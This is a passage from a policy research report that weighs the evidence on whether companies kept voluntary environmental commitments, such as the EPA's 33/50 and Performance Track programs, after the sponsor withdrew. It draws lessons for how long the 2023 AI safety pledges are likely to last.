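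Nobody can observe what members would have done without the program, so researchers check whether members' and non-members' releases moved together before it began. Hoang and colleagues found that average releases did so from 1988 to 1990 and separated only after 1991. However, three years is a short period for such a check, and the EPA's totals for the same years show future members cutting much faster than the rest. Both findings can be true because a few very large plants dominate the EPA's totals, which are in pounds, while Hoang and colleagues averaged the logarithms of plants' releases, which gives small plants as much weight as large ones. They also weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Innes and Sam, who studied a smaller group of companies, found the opposite pattern from the EPA's, with non-members cutting faster before the program. The evidence for parallel trends therefore depends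 a good deal on how releases are measured and which companies are studied.

Hoang and colleagues compared each plant with its own earlier record and adjusted for other influences on its releases. These included government inspections, local air quality and income, the environmental voting record of the state's politicians, and membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They estimated the effect of 33/50 separately for the years it ran and for two periods after it ended.

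### A gap that lasted until 2013

By their main estimate, membership reduced a plant's toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by 25% in 1991–95, 33% in 1996–2004 and 28% in 2005–13. Each figure compares the change in members' releases since the years before the program with the change in non-members' releases.

These percentages are slightly too high. The regression measures differences in logarithms, and Hoang and colleagues read a coefficient of −0.246 directly as a cut of about 25%. This approximation is close for small effects but becomes less accurate as they grow. The exact cut is 1 − e^(−0.246), or 22%. The table gives the coefficients from all three methods, with the exact percentage cuts in brackets.

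| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −0.246 (22%) | −0.330 (28%) | −0.277 (24%) |
| Using EPA invitations | −0.666 (49%) | −0.935 (61%) | −0.894 (59%) |
| Allowing for last year's releases | −0.073 (7%) | −0.117 (11%) | −0.054 (5%) |

Hoang and colleagues' main estimates don't support a second round of cuts by members after the EPA left. Readers could easily infer one from the abstract, which reports that members cut emissions "by an additional 20-30% after the program had ended". If a member plant would have released 100 units in each period without the program, the exact percentages imply that it released 78 during the program, 72 in the years just after it, and 76 in the final period. The further cut was at most 6 units, most of which later disappeared, and differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Only the estimates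 based on EPA invitations show further cuts of the size that the abstract describes.

The main estimates show that members and non-members both kept reducing their releases, and the gap between them that opened during the program stayed about the same for 18 years. The gap would have closed if members had returned to their earlier practices or if other plants had caught up.

The later estimates are also less reliable, because plants enter and leave the database. The main analysis has 197,556 yearly records for 23,285 plants, so the average plant appears in only 8 or 9 of the 26 years. The figure for 2005–13 covers only plants that were still open and reporting these chemicals, so it excludes those that had closed or stopped using them.

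Members' releases of the other 579 chemicals in the database, which the program did not target, were also lower. The main estimate, after the same conversion from logarithms, is 10% lower during the program, 23% lower in 1996–2004 and 44% lower in 2005–13. Hoang and colleagues suggest that companies applied what they learned from 33/50 to their other chemicals. That may explain part of the result, but it would be odd for a program to have its largest effect on chemicals it did not target, a decade or more after it closed. Members' and non-members' releases may have been diverging for other reasons, for instance because members were bigger companies with more money to spend on new equipment. If so, part of the lasting gap in the 17 targeted chemicals probably has the same cause.

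Hoang and colleagues presented these estimates at a conference in 2016, and the paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal under that title. The same three researchers later published two related articles. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) examines the methods plants used. *Reducing Toxic Chemical Pollution in Response to Multiple Information Signals* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2018) examines how firms responded to the program together with the EPA's publication of data on how toxic each chemical was.

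### Using the EPA's invitations

Companies chose whether to join 33/50, and those that did may have been planning to cut pollution anyway. Hoang and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant joins but is otherwise unrelated to its later pollution. They used the EPA's first round of invitations, in March 1991. If the agency had picked companies in a way unrelated to their pollution trends, the invitations would work a little like a lottery.

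Suppose that 50% of plants whose owners received an early invitation joined, compared with 20% of other plants, and that releases fell by 12 percentage points more in the invited group. If the invitation affected releases only by persuading plants to join, the 30 extra members in every 100 plants account for the whole 12 points, so the effect of joining must be 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40 points.

But if the invited companies would have cut their releases by 6 points more even without the letter, joining accounts for only 6 of the 12 points. Its true effect is then 20 points, though the method would still give 40. In this example, dividing by 0.3 makes any error more than three times as large, so it matters a great deal how the EPA chose which companies to invite first.

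The researchers' two papers give different accounts of how the EPA chose the first 600 companies. In 2016, Hoang and colleagues wrote that the agency chose them because *Fortune* magazine ranked them among the top firms, not because of their emissions. In 2017, McGuire and colleagues wrote that it chose them by their total emissions of the 33/50 chemicals. The EPA's own report supports the second account. It describes the "Top 600" as the companies with the largest releases, and the 509 companies it eventually counted in this group were responsible for about two thirds of the 1988 total.

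This weakens the instrument considerably. Comparing each plant with its own past accounts for big polluters' higher starting levels, but not for the possibility that they were going to cut faster anyway. They may have had more cheap improvements left to make. The TRI had also just brought them bad publicity by starting to show the public which companies released the most. EPA staff followed up more closely with this group too, which could have led plants to cut pollution whether or not they enrolled. McGuire and colleagues adjusted for the parent company's 1990 emissions, which helps with some of these problems, but the 2016 analysis did not make this adjustment.

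Evidence from another program suggests that an invitation alone can lead plants to cut emissions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), an EPA working paper on Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative, found that invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. If the same was true of 33/50, the method attributes to membership reductions that the invitation caused.

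The large estimates in the middle row of the table are therefore poor evidence that members made further cuts after 1995. Researchers often test instruments by checking whether several of them agree, but Hoang and colleagues could not do this in their main version because it used only one, the invitation. When they instead used the share of other firms in the industry that had joined, they got similar or larger effects. That instrument has problems too, because more firms may join in industries where pollution is becoming easier to cut.

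The bottom row of the table comes from a dynamic panel model, in which a plant's releases depend partly on its releases the year before. Its estimates look much weaker, and the one for 2005–13 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They are not directly comparable with the others, because the estimated carryover of releases from one year to the next is almost complete, which makes the coefficients closer to an extra change each year than to a total gap. The model also failed the Hansen test, a standard check on whether a set of instruments is valid, and Hoang and colleagues warn that its results may be biased. These results are therefore not a sound reason to accept or reject the main finding.

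### Which kinds of effort continued

A plant can reduce its releases by producing less waste or by dealing with the waste it produces. The EPA prefers the first approach, which it calls source reduction. Eaton Corporation, for instance, planned to replace a toxic solvent it used to clean metal parts. Eastman Kodak could not find a substitute for one of its solvents, so it changed its equipment and processes to lose less of the solvent. For waste that a plant produces, the EPA ranks recycling first, then burning for energy, and then treatment, which destroys or stabilizes the chemical.

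McGuire and colleagues studied which of these methods members used, in a sample of about 12,000 plants. The table shows how many percentage points membership added to the probability that a plant used each method for the 17 chemicals in a given year. Asterisks mark results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source reduction | +9 | −5 | −4* |
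| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Burning for energy | +10 | +4* | 0* |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

During the program, members did more treatment, recycling and source reduction. Afterward they remained more likely to treat and recycle their waste, but they were no more likely than other plants to start new source reduction, and for some years they were slightly less likely. The largest and longest-lasting increase was in treatment, the method the EPA liked least. McGuire and colleagues think this may be because the program set targets for releases but left the method open, so plants may have picked whatever was simplest and cheapest.

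The drop in source reduction is less bad than it looks, because plants report only the new measures they take each year. A plant that replaced a solvent in 1993 may still have been avoiding that pollution in 2003 with nothing new to report. McGuire and colleagues could not tell how long such measures lasted. They also had no figures on the use of any of these methods before the program, so they could not compare use before and after it. They relied on the EPA's invitations instead, and the doubts about those invitations apply to these results too.

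Hoang and colleagues found a similar decline in their earlier paper, where they counted source reduction measures and did have a few years of data from before the program. Members took about 0.6 more measures per plant each year than non-members during the program, 0.1 more in 1996–2004, and no more in 2005–13. Using a dynamic panel model that passed the Hansen test for this question, they found an effect only while the program was running.

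Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam found that members filed more environmental patents during the program and that filings fell after it ended, a pattern Hoang and colleagues call "spike and bust". Hoang and colleagues also point out that patents are an imperfect measure of effort, because companies don't patent every improvement, they leave some patents unused, and researchers can't match patents to particular chemicals. But the patent records and the plants' own reports are separate sources, and both suggest that members' search for new ways to prevent pollution slowed after the EPA left.

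This fits the prediction that firms keep what they have already built but add little to it. Members already had treatment equipment, while looking for new ways to avoid waste took fresh money every year, and after 1995 the EPA no longer asked them for results. The fit is imperfect. Treatment can also be expensive to run, and members may have kept it up partly because new air pollution rules were on the way.

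### Did the program have an effect at all?

Economists disagree about whether membership reduced pollution even while the program was running. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the apparent effect disappears after accounting for earlier reductions and the overall downward trend. Innes and Sam also accounted for year-to-year changes, in a broader set of industries, and still found an effect. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the lasting gap reflects the kind of company that joined, and 33/50 offers no evidence about what happens to a program's effect after the sponsor leaves.

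Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide which plants were members. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, found that member companies in their data owned more than 5,800 plants but had enrolled only 1,033 of them. Most earlier studies had counted all of a member company's plants, or the company as a whole. When Bi and Khanna counted only enrolled plants, membership sped up the decline in releases by about 35% a year. When they counted every plant member companies owned, the figure was about 6%.

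However, counting only enrolled plants can exaggerate the effect. Bi and Khanna acknowledge that a company may have picked its plants for reasons researchers can't see, such as a plan to replace old equipment there. To address this, they used instrumental variables, including the first two rounds of EPA invitations. They had found that the first round alone predicted enrollment too weakly to be reliable, which is another reason to doubt the large estimates in the 2016 paper.

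It is also unclear which plants Hoang and colleagues counted as members. They write that they observed membership plant by plant, but member plants make up about 23% of their yearly records. Even if all 1,033 enrolled plants had reported every year from 1991 to 2013, they would make up only about 12%. The 2016 paper may therefore have counted many plants that companies never enrolled. Its main result for 1991–95 is close to Bi and Khanna's lower figure, since 6% a year for five years compounds to a gap of about 26%.

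Few studies cover the years just after the program closed, and later papers don't always describe them accurately. In the abstract of *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) give the study period as 1988–1995 and report that members reduced their releases significantly faster. Their 2008 draft covers the same years. McGuire and colleagues, however, write that the 2012 article covered the two years after the program and found no effect on emissions in them, which would be important evidence against persistence if correct. This null result may appear in the full article, but it does not seem to be one of its main findings.

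The evidence that the reductions lasted has a similar problem. In their draft, Bi and Khanna credit Sam and Innes with finding that members' releases were still lower in 1996–98, but the article that Innes and Sam published in 2008 uses data on releases only up to 1995. *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?* (Sam, Innes and Khanna, 2006) provides firmer support. It found that membership reduced pollution both during the program and after it. Membership also encouraged companies to adopt total quality environmental management, a system that treats pollution as a defect to keep reducing. This system cut releases further, and membership made it more effective in the years after the program. This is some of the best evidence that a short program can change how a company works, although companies that were already well managed may have been more likely both to join and to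 benefit.

Binding rules also make the program's effect harder to isolate. The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals covered two of the 17 substances, and one of them, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction between 1988 and 1996. The ban can't explain the whole decline, since releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by half between 1988 and 1995. But the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 listed all 17 as hazardous air pollutants, and companies expected technology standards for these pollutants from about 2000, so some may have cut releases early to prepare.

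Rules like these affect members and non-members alike, so difference-in-differences removes much of their influence. Some remains if members used more of the banned solvents or owned more of the large plants that regulators watched most closely. After 2000, the standards could also have narrowed the gap by forcing non-members to catch up. Hoang and colleagues found only a slight narrowing, which is some evidence for a lasting effect. Still, a member may have kept its releases low in 2005 because the law by then largely required it.

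On balance, there is strong evidence that releases at member plants did not rebound after the program ended, but moderate evidence at best that the program itself kept them lower. There is little reason to believe that it led members to make large extra cuts after it closed.

### Lessons for the AI pledges

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that members of 33/50 kept treating and recycling their waste with equipment they already had, while their lead in finding new ways to prevent waste soon disappeared. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will keep the marking tools and security they have already built, and red-teaming will be more likely to decline. That could do more harm than the decline in source reduction did, because an AI developer gets little use from old tests once it has a new model, whereas a plant that stopped looking for improvements in 1996 could still benefit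 from those it had made in 1993.

Conditions in 1995 were also more favorable to keeping voluntary commitments. The EPA ended 33/50 on schedule, declared it a success, and continued to regulate the same plants, with stricter rules on the way. The AI companies saw a new president revoke the central order of the old policy, and federal rules became less likely. If fear of regulation kept chemical companies to their reductions, the 33/50 results overstate how well the AI pledges are likely to last.

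Publicity, however, may make breaking a promise more damaging for AI developers than it was for 33/50 members. Few people knew which companies belonged to 33/50, whereas the leading AI developers made their promises at the White House and get constant press attention. But outsiders would first have to notice the broken promise, and AI has no equivalent of the TRI, which requires yearly figures for each plant.

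Researchers can't easily repeat the 33/50 studies for AI, even with better data. Those studies had thousands of non-member plants to compare with and at least three years of figures from before the program. Only sixteen companies made the 2023 AI commitments, and they included most of the leading American developers. The obvious exception, xAI, was founded that same year, so it has no record from before the commitments.

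## Case histories of programs that were cancelled, replaced or handed over

The EPA closed 33/50 on schedule, and plants kept reporting their releases afterward because the law required it. Few voluntary programs end in such an orderly way. In March 2009, less than two months after President Barack Obama took office, the agency cancelled Performance Track, which it had long called its flagship voluntary program. State governments and a group of former members carried on parts of it. In 2010 the EPA announced the end of Climate Leaders, another voluntary program, partly because new rules made greenhouse gas reporting compulsory. The records of these programs contain a lot of detail about what happened to their rewards, data and names, but little about whether members kept their promises.

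### What Performance Track's members promised

The EPA launched Performance Track in June 2000, near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, and kept it running throughout George W. Bush's. Its members were individual sites, including factories, air force bases, lodges in national parks and a city wastewater utility.

According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), a member site had to comply substantially with existing environmental rules and set itself four measurable goals that went beyond them, such as using less water. Membership lasted three years at a time, and each site reported its progress to the EPA every year.

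In return, the EPA praised members publicly, treated them as a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some rules for them, such as the limit on how long they could store hazardous waste.

Membership rose from 228 sites in 2000 to 547 at the end of 2008, according to the EPA's final progress report, published in May 2009. In 2008, 84 sites joined but the total grew by only eight, so about 76 must have left or failed to renew. That was about 14% of the members, lost while the EPA was still fully engaged. If some sites dropped their goals after 2009, part of that loss would be ordinary turnover.

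Five organizations owned 142 of the 547 sites: the US Postal Service (37), Johnson & Johnson (36), the resort operator Forever Resorts (28), the energy company Covanta (21) and 3M (20). One head-office decision could therefore keep or end the commitments of dozens of member sites.

### How well members had kept their promises

Members often missed their goals even under EPA oversight. In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, checked 30 sites and found that only two had met all their commitments over a three-year term. The agency replied that the sites had met more than half of their commitments overall, and that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" that nobody could reasonably expect sites to reach in full. Both accounts can be correct. If a site had four goals and a 60% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all four only about 13%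 of the time.

Environmental groups questioned whether some members belonged in the program. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, wrote in 2006 that 14 members appeared to have violated federal environmental laws at least six times in the previous twelve quarters. It also argued that some manufacturers were releasing more toxic pollution than before they joined. The EPA answered that some increases came from higher production or changes in how sites estimated their releases. The Inspector General found that most members in a random sample of 40 released less than the average for their industry, but some did worse.

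Coglianese and Nash spent several years studying who joined the EPA's program. They examined the membership rolls and the agency's screening of applicants, compared five members with similar sites outside the program, and surveyed a larger group of members and non-members. Members were generally decent environmental performers, but there was little evidence that they did better than similar sites that had not joined. They differed most from non-members in being "extroverted", Coglianese and Nash's term for valuing government recognition and seeking contact with officials and community groups.

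The EPA partly funded this research. Before the program closed, Coglianese told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that the agency had not shown that the program made much difference.

This finding makes it harder to predict how members would behave after the closure. An extroverted site loses the government attention it valued most, but it is also the most likely to look for another group to join. By the same reasoning, a company's signature on a White House AI pledge is better evidence that it values good relations with the government than that it is unusually careful with its models.

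The EPA's final report is more flattering. Members reported that they had cut their yearly water use by a combined 2.87 billion gallons and their greenhouse gas emissions by 366,948 metric tons, and had conserved 24,864 acres of land. However, the figures include only sites that completed at least one three-year term, excluding those that dropped out earlier. The water total comes from 179 members that had chosen water as one of their goals, and a site that expected its water use to rise could choose a different goal. Even so, a few of the totals worsened, including members' use of hazardous materials, which rose by 56,543 tons.

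John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, had warned the EPA in 2005 not to confuse correlation with causation in figures like these. He urged the agency to find out whether members would have made the same improvements anyway.

### Why the EPA cancelled Performance Track

In December 2008, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* quoted Lisa Jackson, who became Obama's first head of the EPA, as calling Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Obama announced her nomination six days later.

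She was more diplomatic when she halted it on 16 March 2009. In the EPA memo *Next Steps for the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009), she told members that the program was "developed in a different era and may not speak to today's challenges". She added that members of Congress and others had asked the agency to pause and consider other approaches.

In the same memo, Jackson wrote that many leading companies had cut their emissions and energy use, nearly always because it was in their economic interest. If she was right, Performance Track had done little to cause these improvements, and they would continue after it ended.

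Money and staff probably mattered too. Officials in some of the EPA's regulatory offices doubted that special benefits were worth creating for so few sites. In August 2009 Lisa Heinzerling, who had recently taken over the office that ran Performance Track, told an advisory subcommittee that the agency had a renewed sense of the importance of its core regulatory work, according to EPA meeting notes (2009).

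The Obama administration was turning toward regulation when it cancelled a voluntary environmental program. An important difference from AI policy is that the program's members had no reason to think binding rules had become less likely, whereas AI companies did in 2025. A company that kept its environmental goals after 2009 may have done so partly because it expected stricter rules.

### What happened to the rewards and the data

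On 25 March, nine days after Jackson's decision, the EPA (2009) sent members a letter with precise instructions, which the table summarizes.

| Part of the program | What the EPA decided |
|---|---|
| Membership | Sites should no longer call themselves members |
| Certificates and awards | Sites could keep displaying them as recognition of past achievement |
| Low priority for inspections | Ended |
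| Relaxed rules | Sites would have to stop using them, with details to follow |
| Annual reports for 2008 | Sites no longer needed to send them to the EPA |
| Existing data | The EPA would archive them and keep the website up for a time |
| Applications from fall 2008 | The EPA would not admit any new members |
| Agreements with states and outside supporters | The EPA would cancel them |
| Evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Would continue |

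The Federal Register's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) made the closure official on 14 May. A month later, the EPA told its staff to stop providing the remaining regulatory benefits. It also removed the markers that identified members in its compliance database, so that inspectors would no longer treat members differently.

These steps made it clear to members that the sponsor had withdrawn. The companies that made the 2023 AI commitments never received such a letter. They can still present themselves as participants, and outsiders can still hold them to their commitments, whereas a Performance Track site that dropped its goals in 2010 had already stopped being a member.

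The EPA's decision to stop collecting sites' annual results did the most damage to later research. It encouraged sites to keep measuring their progress in 2008 and beyond, but its final report ends with figures for 2007 because it no longer gathered the data. The program's last full year therefore has no comparable total, and researchers using these reports can't compare members' performance just before the closure with their performance just after it.

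### State programs and the members' own successor

In its letter, the EPA urged members to stay in their states' programs, or to join one if they hadn't already. More than 20 states ran programs similar to Performance Track, some of them older than the federal one. In 2014, when Coglianese and Nash published their article, at least 15 states still had nearly identical programs. A site in one of these states could keep an official sponsor, an annual report and some public recognition, but state officials could not offer it a lower priority for federal inspections.

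Former members also organized their own successor. Soon after Performance Track began, many of its first members set up a nonprofit, the Performance Track Participants Association, to share good practice and talk with the agency, according to an EPA fact sheet (2008). In May 2009, two of the association's leaders ran a conference workshop called "Life After Performance Track", where they proposed ways for members to continue without the EPA.

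The result was the Stewardship Action Council, which started in January 2011, about 20 months after the official closure. The council's *Joining Together to Create a Sustainable World* (2011) set out two kinds of membership. Industrial sites would generally set measurable goals and report on them publicly, while universities, government bodies and nonprofits could support the council without setting goals.

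In June 2011 the Stewardship Action Council (2011) named 23 charter members. It described them as companies, but several were sites with the same owner, and the 23 belonged to only about a dozen organizations. At least nine, including a BMW factory and three Covanta plants, also appear on the EPA's last list of Performance Track members. Even if all 23 had been in Performance Track, they would have made up only about 4% of its 547 members.

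The largest participants in Performance Track had brought few of their sites into the council at this stage. Johnson & Johnson had 36 sites in the old program and three among the council's charter members. Covanta went from 21 sites to three. 3M and the Postal Service had no sites on the charter list.

By May 2012 the Stewardship Action Council (2012) had 73 members. Two years later, Coglianese and Nash reported that it was still operating and had more than 100 members, including about 20 state environmental agencies and some former Performance Track participants. That total is not directly comparable with the EPA's 547, because it includes organizations that never committed to making improvements.

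The council may have started small partly because it couldn't inherit the EPA's name. Stephan Sylvan, an EPA official, told the advisory subcommittee that an initiative can't carry the agency's brand unless the agency makes the final decisions. The agency often remains an adviser when it passes a program to an outside group, but the group's materials don't usually mention that the EPA started it. The council also couldn't reduce inspections or speed up permits. It could offer meetings, public reporting and whatever reputation it built for itself.

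The low number of charter members suggests that many sites saw little value in membership without the EPA, as the club theory would predict. It doesn't prove that the other sites abandoned their goals, since a factory can save water without being a member.

### Individual sites after 2009

The EPA's final report predicted that many members would continue their work on water "even though the program has been halted". It gave several examples, including Intel, which was still trying to reduce water use at a factory in Arizona. The report came out two months after Jackson's decision, so it could not show how long these efforts lasted.

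The Intel example also shows how hard it is to credit Performance Track. Intel had run an extensive water conservation program at the site since construction began in the mid-1990s, several years before Performance Track existed. The factory is in a dry region, and the city of Chandler helped Intel put about a billion gallons of water into the ground between 2002 and 2004. Intel had reasons to save water that didn't depend on the EPA's approval.

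A Covanta waste-to-energy plant in Maryland provides one of the few figures from the year the program closed. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Covanta Montgomery Profile* reports that each boiler released an average of 321 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1999 to 2008. In 2009 the figure was 184 tons, apparently also per boiler, which would be a 43% drop. The profile links the drop to a pollution control system. Such equipment takes time to plan and install, so the plant probably decided on it while the program was still running.

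This fits the pattern in 33/50, where plants kept the treatment equipment they had installed. But one year of figures from a single plant is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether the plant bought the system because of Performance Track, a legal requirement or something else. The profile also lists the plant's acceptance into Performance Track among its achievements and notes that the EPA eliminated the program in 2009, so a program can evidently be worth mentioning after it has ended.

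### What the evaluations left out

RAND began evaluating the program in August 2008, before anyone had decided to end it. *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Hassell, Clancy and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the program's concepts, design and implementation had "mixed success". It recommended that the EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programs, but focus them more tightly and find new ways to check members' performance independently.

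Their early findings, which they presented to the advisory subcommittee in August 2009, suggest which benefits might have outlasted the program. Everyone they interviewed valued the exchange of information and contacts with other sites. Participants also said membership had helped them recruit and keep staff, raised morale and made employees more aware of their site's effect on the environment. Some employees had made improvements in their own time. Such contacts and awareness can last for some years after a sponsor withdraws.

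Other benefits depended on the EPA. It had given some sites basic data about their own environmental performance that they lacked, and had adjusted the figures for their operations. Membership had also made managers more comfortable calling the agency with questions. Many sites had previously seen their relationship with the agency as adversarial.

One subcommittee member pointed out a weakness in these interviews, which is that most participants had chosen to join and therefore tended to think well of the program. RAND also found little quantitative evidence on voluntary programs in general. The subcommittee noted that nobody outside the programs had verified their results.

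The evaluations by RAND and by Coglianese and Nash were designed to judge the program as it had operated, not to track members' goals after it closed. The EPA was not going to track them either. Sylvan told the subcommittee that the agency recorded the names of programs it had ended or passed to others and tried to preserve some knowledge of how they had developed, but lacked the resources to study them in depth.

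Some members had to report toxic releases to the TRI, so a researcher could still compare their releases before and after 2009 with those of similar plants, much as Hoang and colleagues did for 33/50. But many members set goals for things that no regulation covered, such as water use and wildlife habitat. Each site also chose its own four goals, so there is no single measure of whether members in general kept their promises.

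### Climate Leaders and compulsory reporting

Climate Leaders, which the EPA started in 2002, required less of the agency and more of corporate managers. The EPA gave companies tools to measure their greenhouse gas emissions, set reduction goals and track progress. It publicly recognized companies that reached their milestones.

Gina McCarthy, then a senior EPA official, told members in September 2010 that the program was ending because its context was "far different" from when it began. She cited new rules requiring greenhouse gas reporting, and climate programs run by states and environmental groups. Earlier that year she had told advisers that "voluntary programs may no longer be the priority" and that the agency might move resources to regulation.

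The new rules replaced only part of Climate Leaders. Companies in the program had measured their emissions and promised to reduce them. Compulsory reporting replaced the voluntary measurement for the emission sources it covered, but the reduction goals remained voluntary and lost their original sponsor.

The duration clause in the 2023 AI commitments could allow the same problem. If a law required AI developers to publish safety reports but did not require the red-teaming or security measures they had also promised, a company could treat the law as releasing it from all its commitments.

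By 2012 the EPA had launched the Center for Corporate Climate Leadership, which it said would build on the legacy of Climate Leaders. The center's main activity was an awards program, so companies that had kept reducing their emissions could again win official recognition after a gap of about two years. However, a list of winners gives no information about former members that quietly abandoned their goals.

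Compulsory reports make it easier to find out what happened to emissions than to the goals of Performance Track members, but the effect of the EPA's departure would still be hard to isolate. At about the same time, Congress failed to pass a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which Coglianese and Nash connect with a renewed interest in voluntary programs. Having to disclose more gave companies a reason to keep their promises, but they could also relax because a federal limit had become less likely. A company that missed its goal in 2012 might have done so because the EPA had left or because the bill had failed.

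### The slow decline of Project XL

A sponsor can lose interest in a program long before it formally withdraws. The EPA started Project XL in 1995 to let individual sites negotiate exemptions from rules if they could show superior environmental performance. According to Coglianese and Nash, the program lost almost all its momentum within a few years but did not officially close until 2003.

Comparing the years just before and just after a program's official closure can miss the effects of earlier neglect. Suppose a hypothetical program's members meet 80% of their goals while officials are attentive. The rate falls to 60% when officials lose interest in the fourth year, and stays there after the program officially closes five years later. The comparison would show no change, although the loss of attention had lowered the rate by 20 percentage points.

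The same could happen with the AI commitments, because some of the government's attention may have faded during the election campaign or between the campaign and January 2025. A study that treats all of 2024 as a year of full sponsorship could underestimate the effect of losing the sponsor.

### How far the cases can show cause

The table lists these programs with 33/50 and sorts them by how the sponsor left. Performance Track has two rows because the EPA cancelled the federal program but other bodies continued parts of it.

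| Program | How the sponsor left | What is known to have continued | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Planned end, 1995 | Members' releases of the targeted chemicals stayed lower relative to other plants' | How much of the difference the program caused |
| Performance Track | Cancellation by a new administration, 2009 | Some sites' projects, at least for a few months | Whether members in general kept their goals |
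| Parts of Performance Track | Partial handover to states and former members | At least 15 state programs and the Stewardship Action Council in 2014 | Whether the successors changed members' conduct |
| Climate Leaders | Partial replacement by law, announced 2010 | Emissions reporting, now compulsory, and EPA awards from 2012 | Whether companies kept their reduction goals |
| Project XL | Neglect, then formal closure in 2003 | The program itself, on paper, for several years | How sites behaved once official interest had faded |

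Case histories can establish some causes well. The documents leave little doubt that the closure of Performance Track led to the Stewardship Action Council. The EPA announced it was leaving, the members' association held a workshop on what to do next, and its proposals led to the new body. The letters and memos also make clear that sites lost their lighter inspections because the program had ended, not because they had broken any rules.

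It is much harder to say whether the EPA's departure changed how sites treated the environment. A researcher would need to know what the same sites would have done if the program had continued, and too much else was changing. Performance Track ended during a recession. Suppose a factory cut its water use from 100 million gallons in 2008 to 90 million in 2009, while its production fell by 15%. It would appear to have kept its promise to save water, even though it used about 6% more water per unit.

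Former members could also find new sponsors. Besides the state programs, there was Save Energy Now LEADER, a very similar program that the US Department of Energy set up after Performance Track closed. A site that continued to save energy might have done so because of the new program. If so, its conduct is evidence that a replacement sponsor works, but it doesn't show what firms do without a sponsor.

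Standards can also slip while a sponsor is still in place. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, never closed its Voluntary Protection Programs, the model for the EPA's Performance Track. But in 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 12% of the sites had at least one average injury or illness rate above that of their industry. Poor results after a sponsor withdraws may therefore not be caused by the withdrawal.

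The choice of cases is another source of error. Performance Track is well documented because it was the EPA's flagship program and its closure was controversial. Smaller programs can disappear almost unnoticed. When the Inspector General tried to count the agency's voluntary programs in 2007, the total ranged from 54 to 133 depending on the source. The EPA then assigned an employee to keep a list, but later gave that person other work and stopped maintaining it. Programs that officials forgot are the closest precedents for the 2023 AI commitments, but they are also the least likely to have left records.

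## Which design features go with better performance

Some voluntary programs set numerical targets, some send in outside inspectors, and some admit any company that writes a letter. Researchers have studied several of these designs, but nearly always while the sponsor was still running the program, so their results are only indirect evidence of what happens after it leaves. A threat of regulation, for example, may work well but only as long as the sponsor is there to back it. Outside inspections may add little while officials are also monitoring companies, but much more after the officials stop.

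### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry offers the best evidence on outside checks because its main voluntary program, Responsible Care, ran for about 15 years without them and then made them compulsory. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading US trade group, created the program in October 1989. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry ran the program itself, so it had no government sponsor to withdraw.

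Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no performance targets, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

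In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used TRI data to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. For example, if plants with 200 workers making similar products usually release 50 units, a plant that releases 60 is a poor performer and one that releases 40 is a good one.

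By this measure, companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and already dirtier than their competitors. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. This finding is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, but that comparison could use only the few companies that joined or left after the program began. None of the methods showed members improving faster.

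The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the program's benefit. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

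Responsible Care seems to have done more for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification became compulsory. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, a reduction of roughly 15% from the same starting rate. The true effect may lie outside this range, but both estimates favor the program. This is possibly because an accident costs a plant's owner a lot of money, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people.

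### Certification after 2005

From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify that they met the program's requirements. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

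*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

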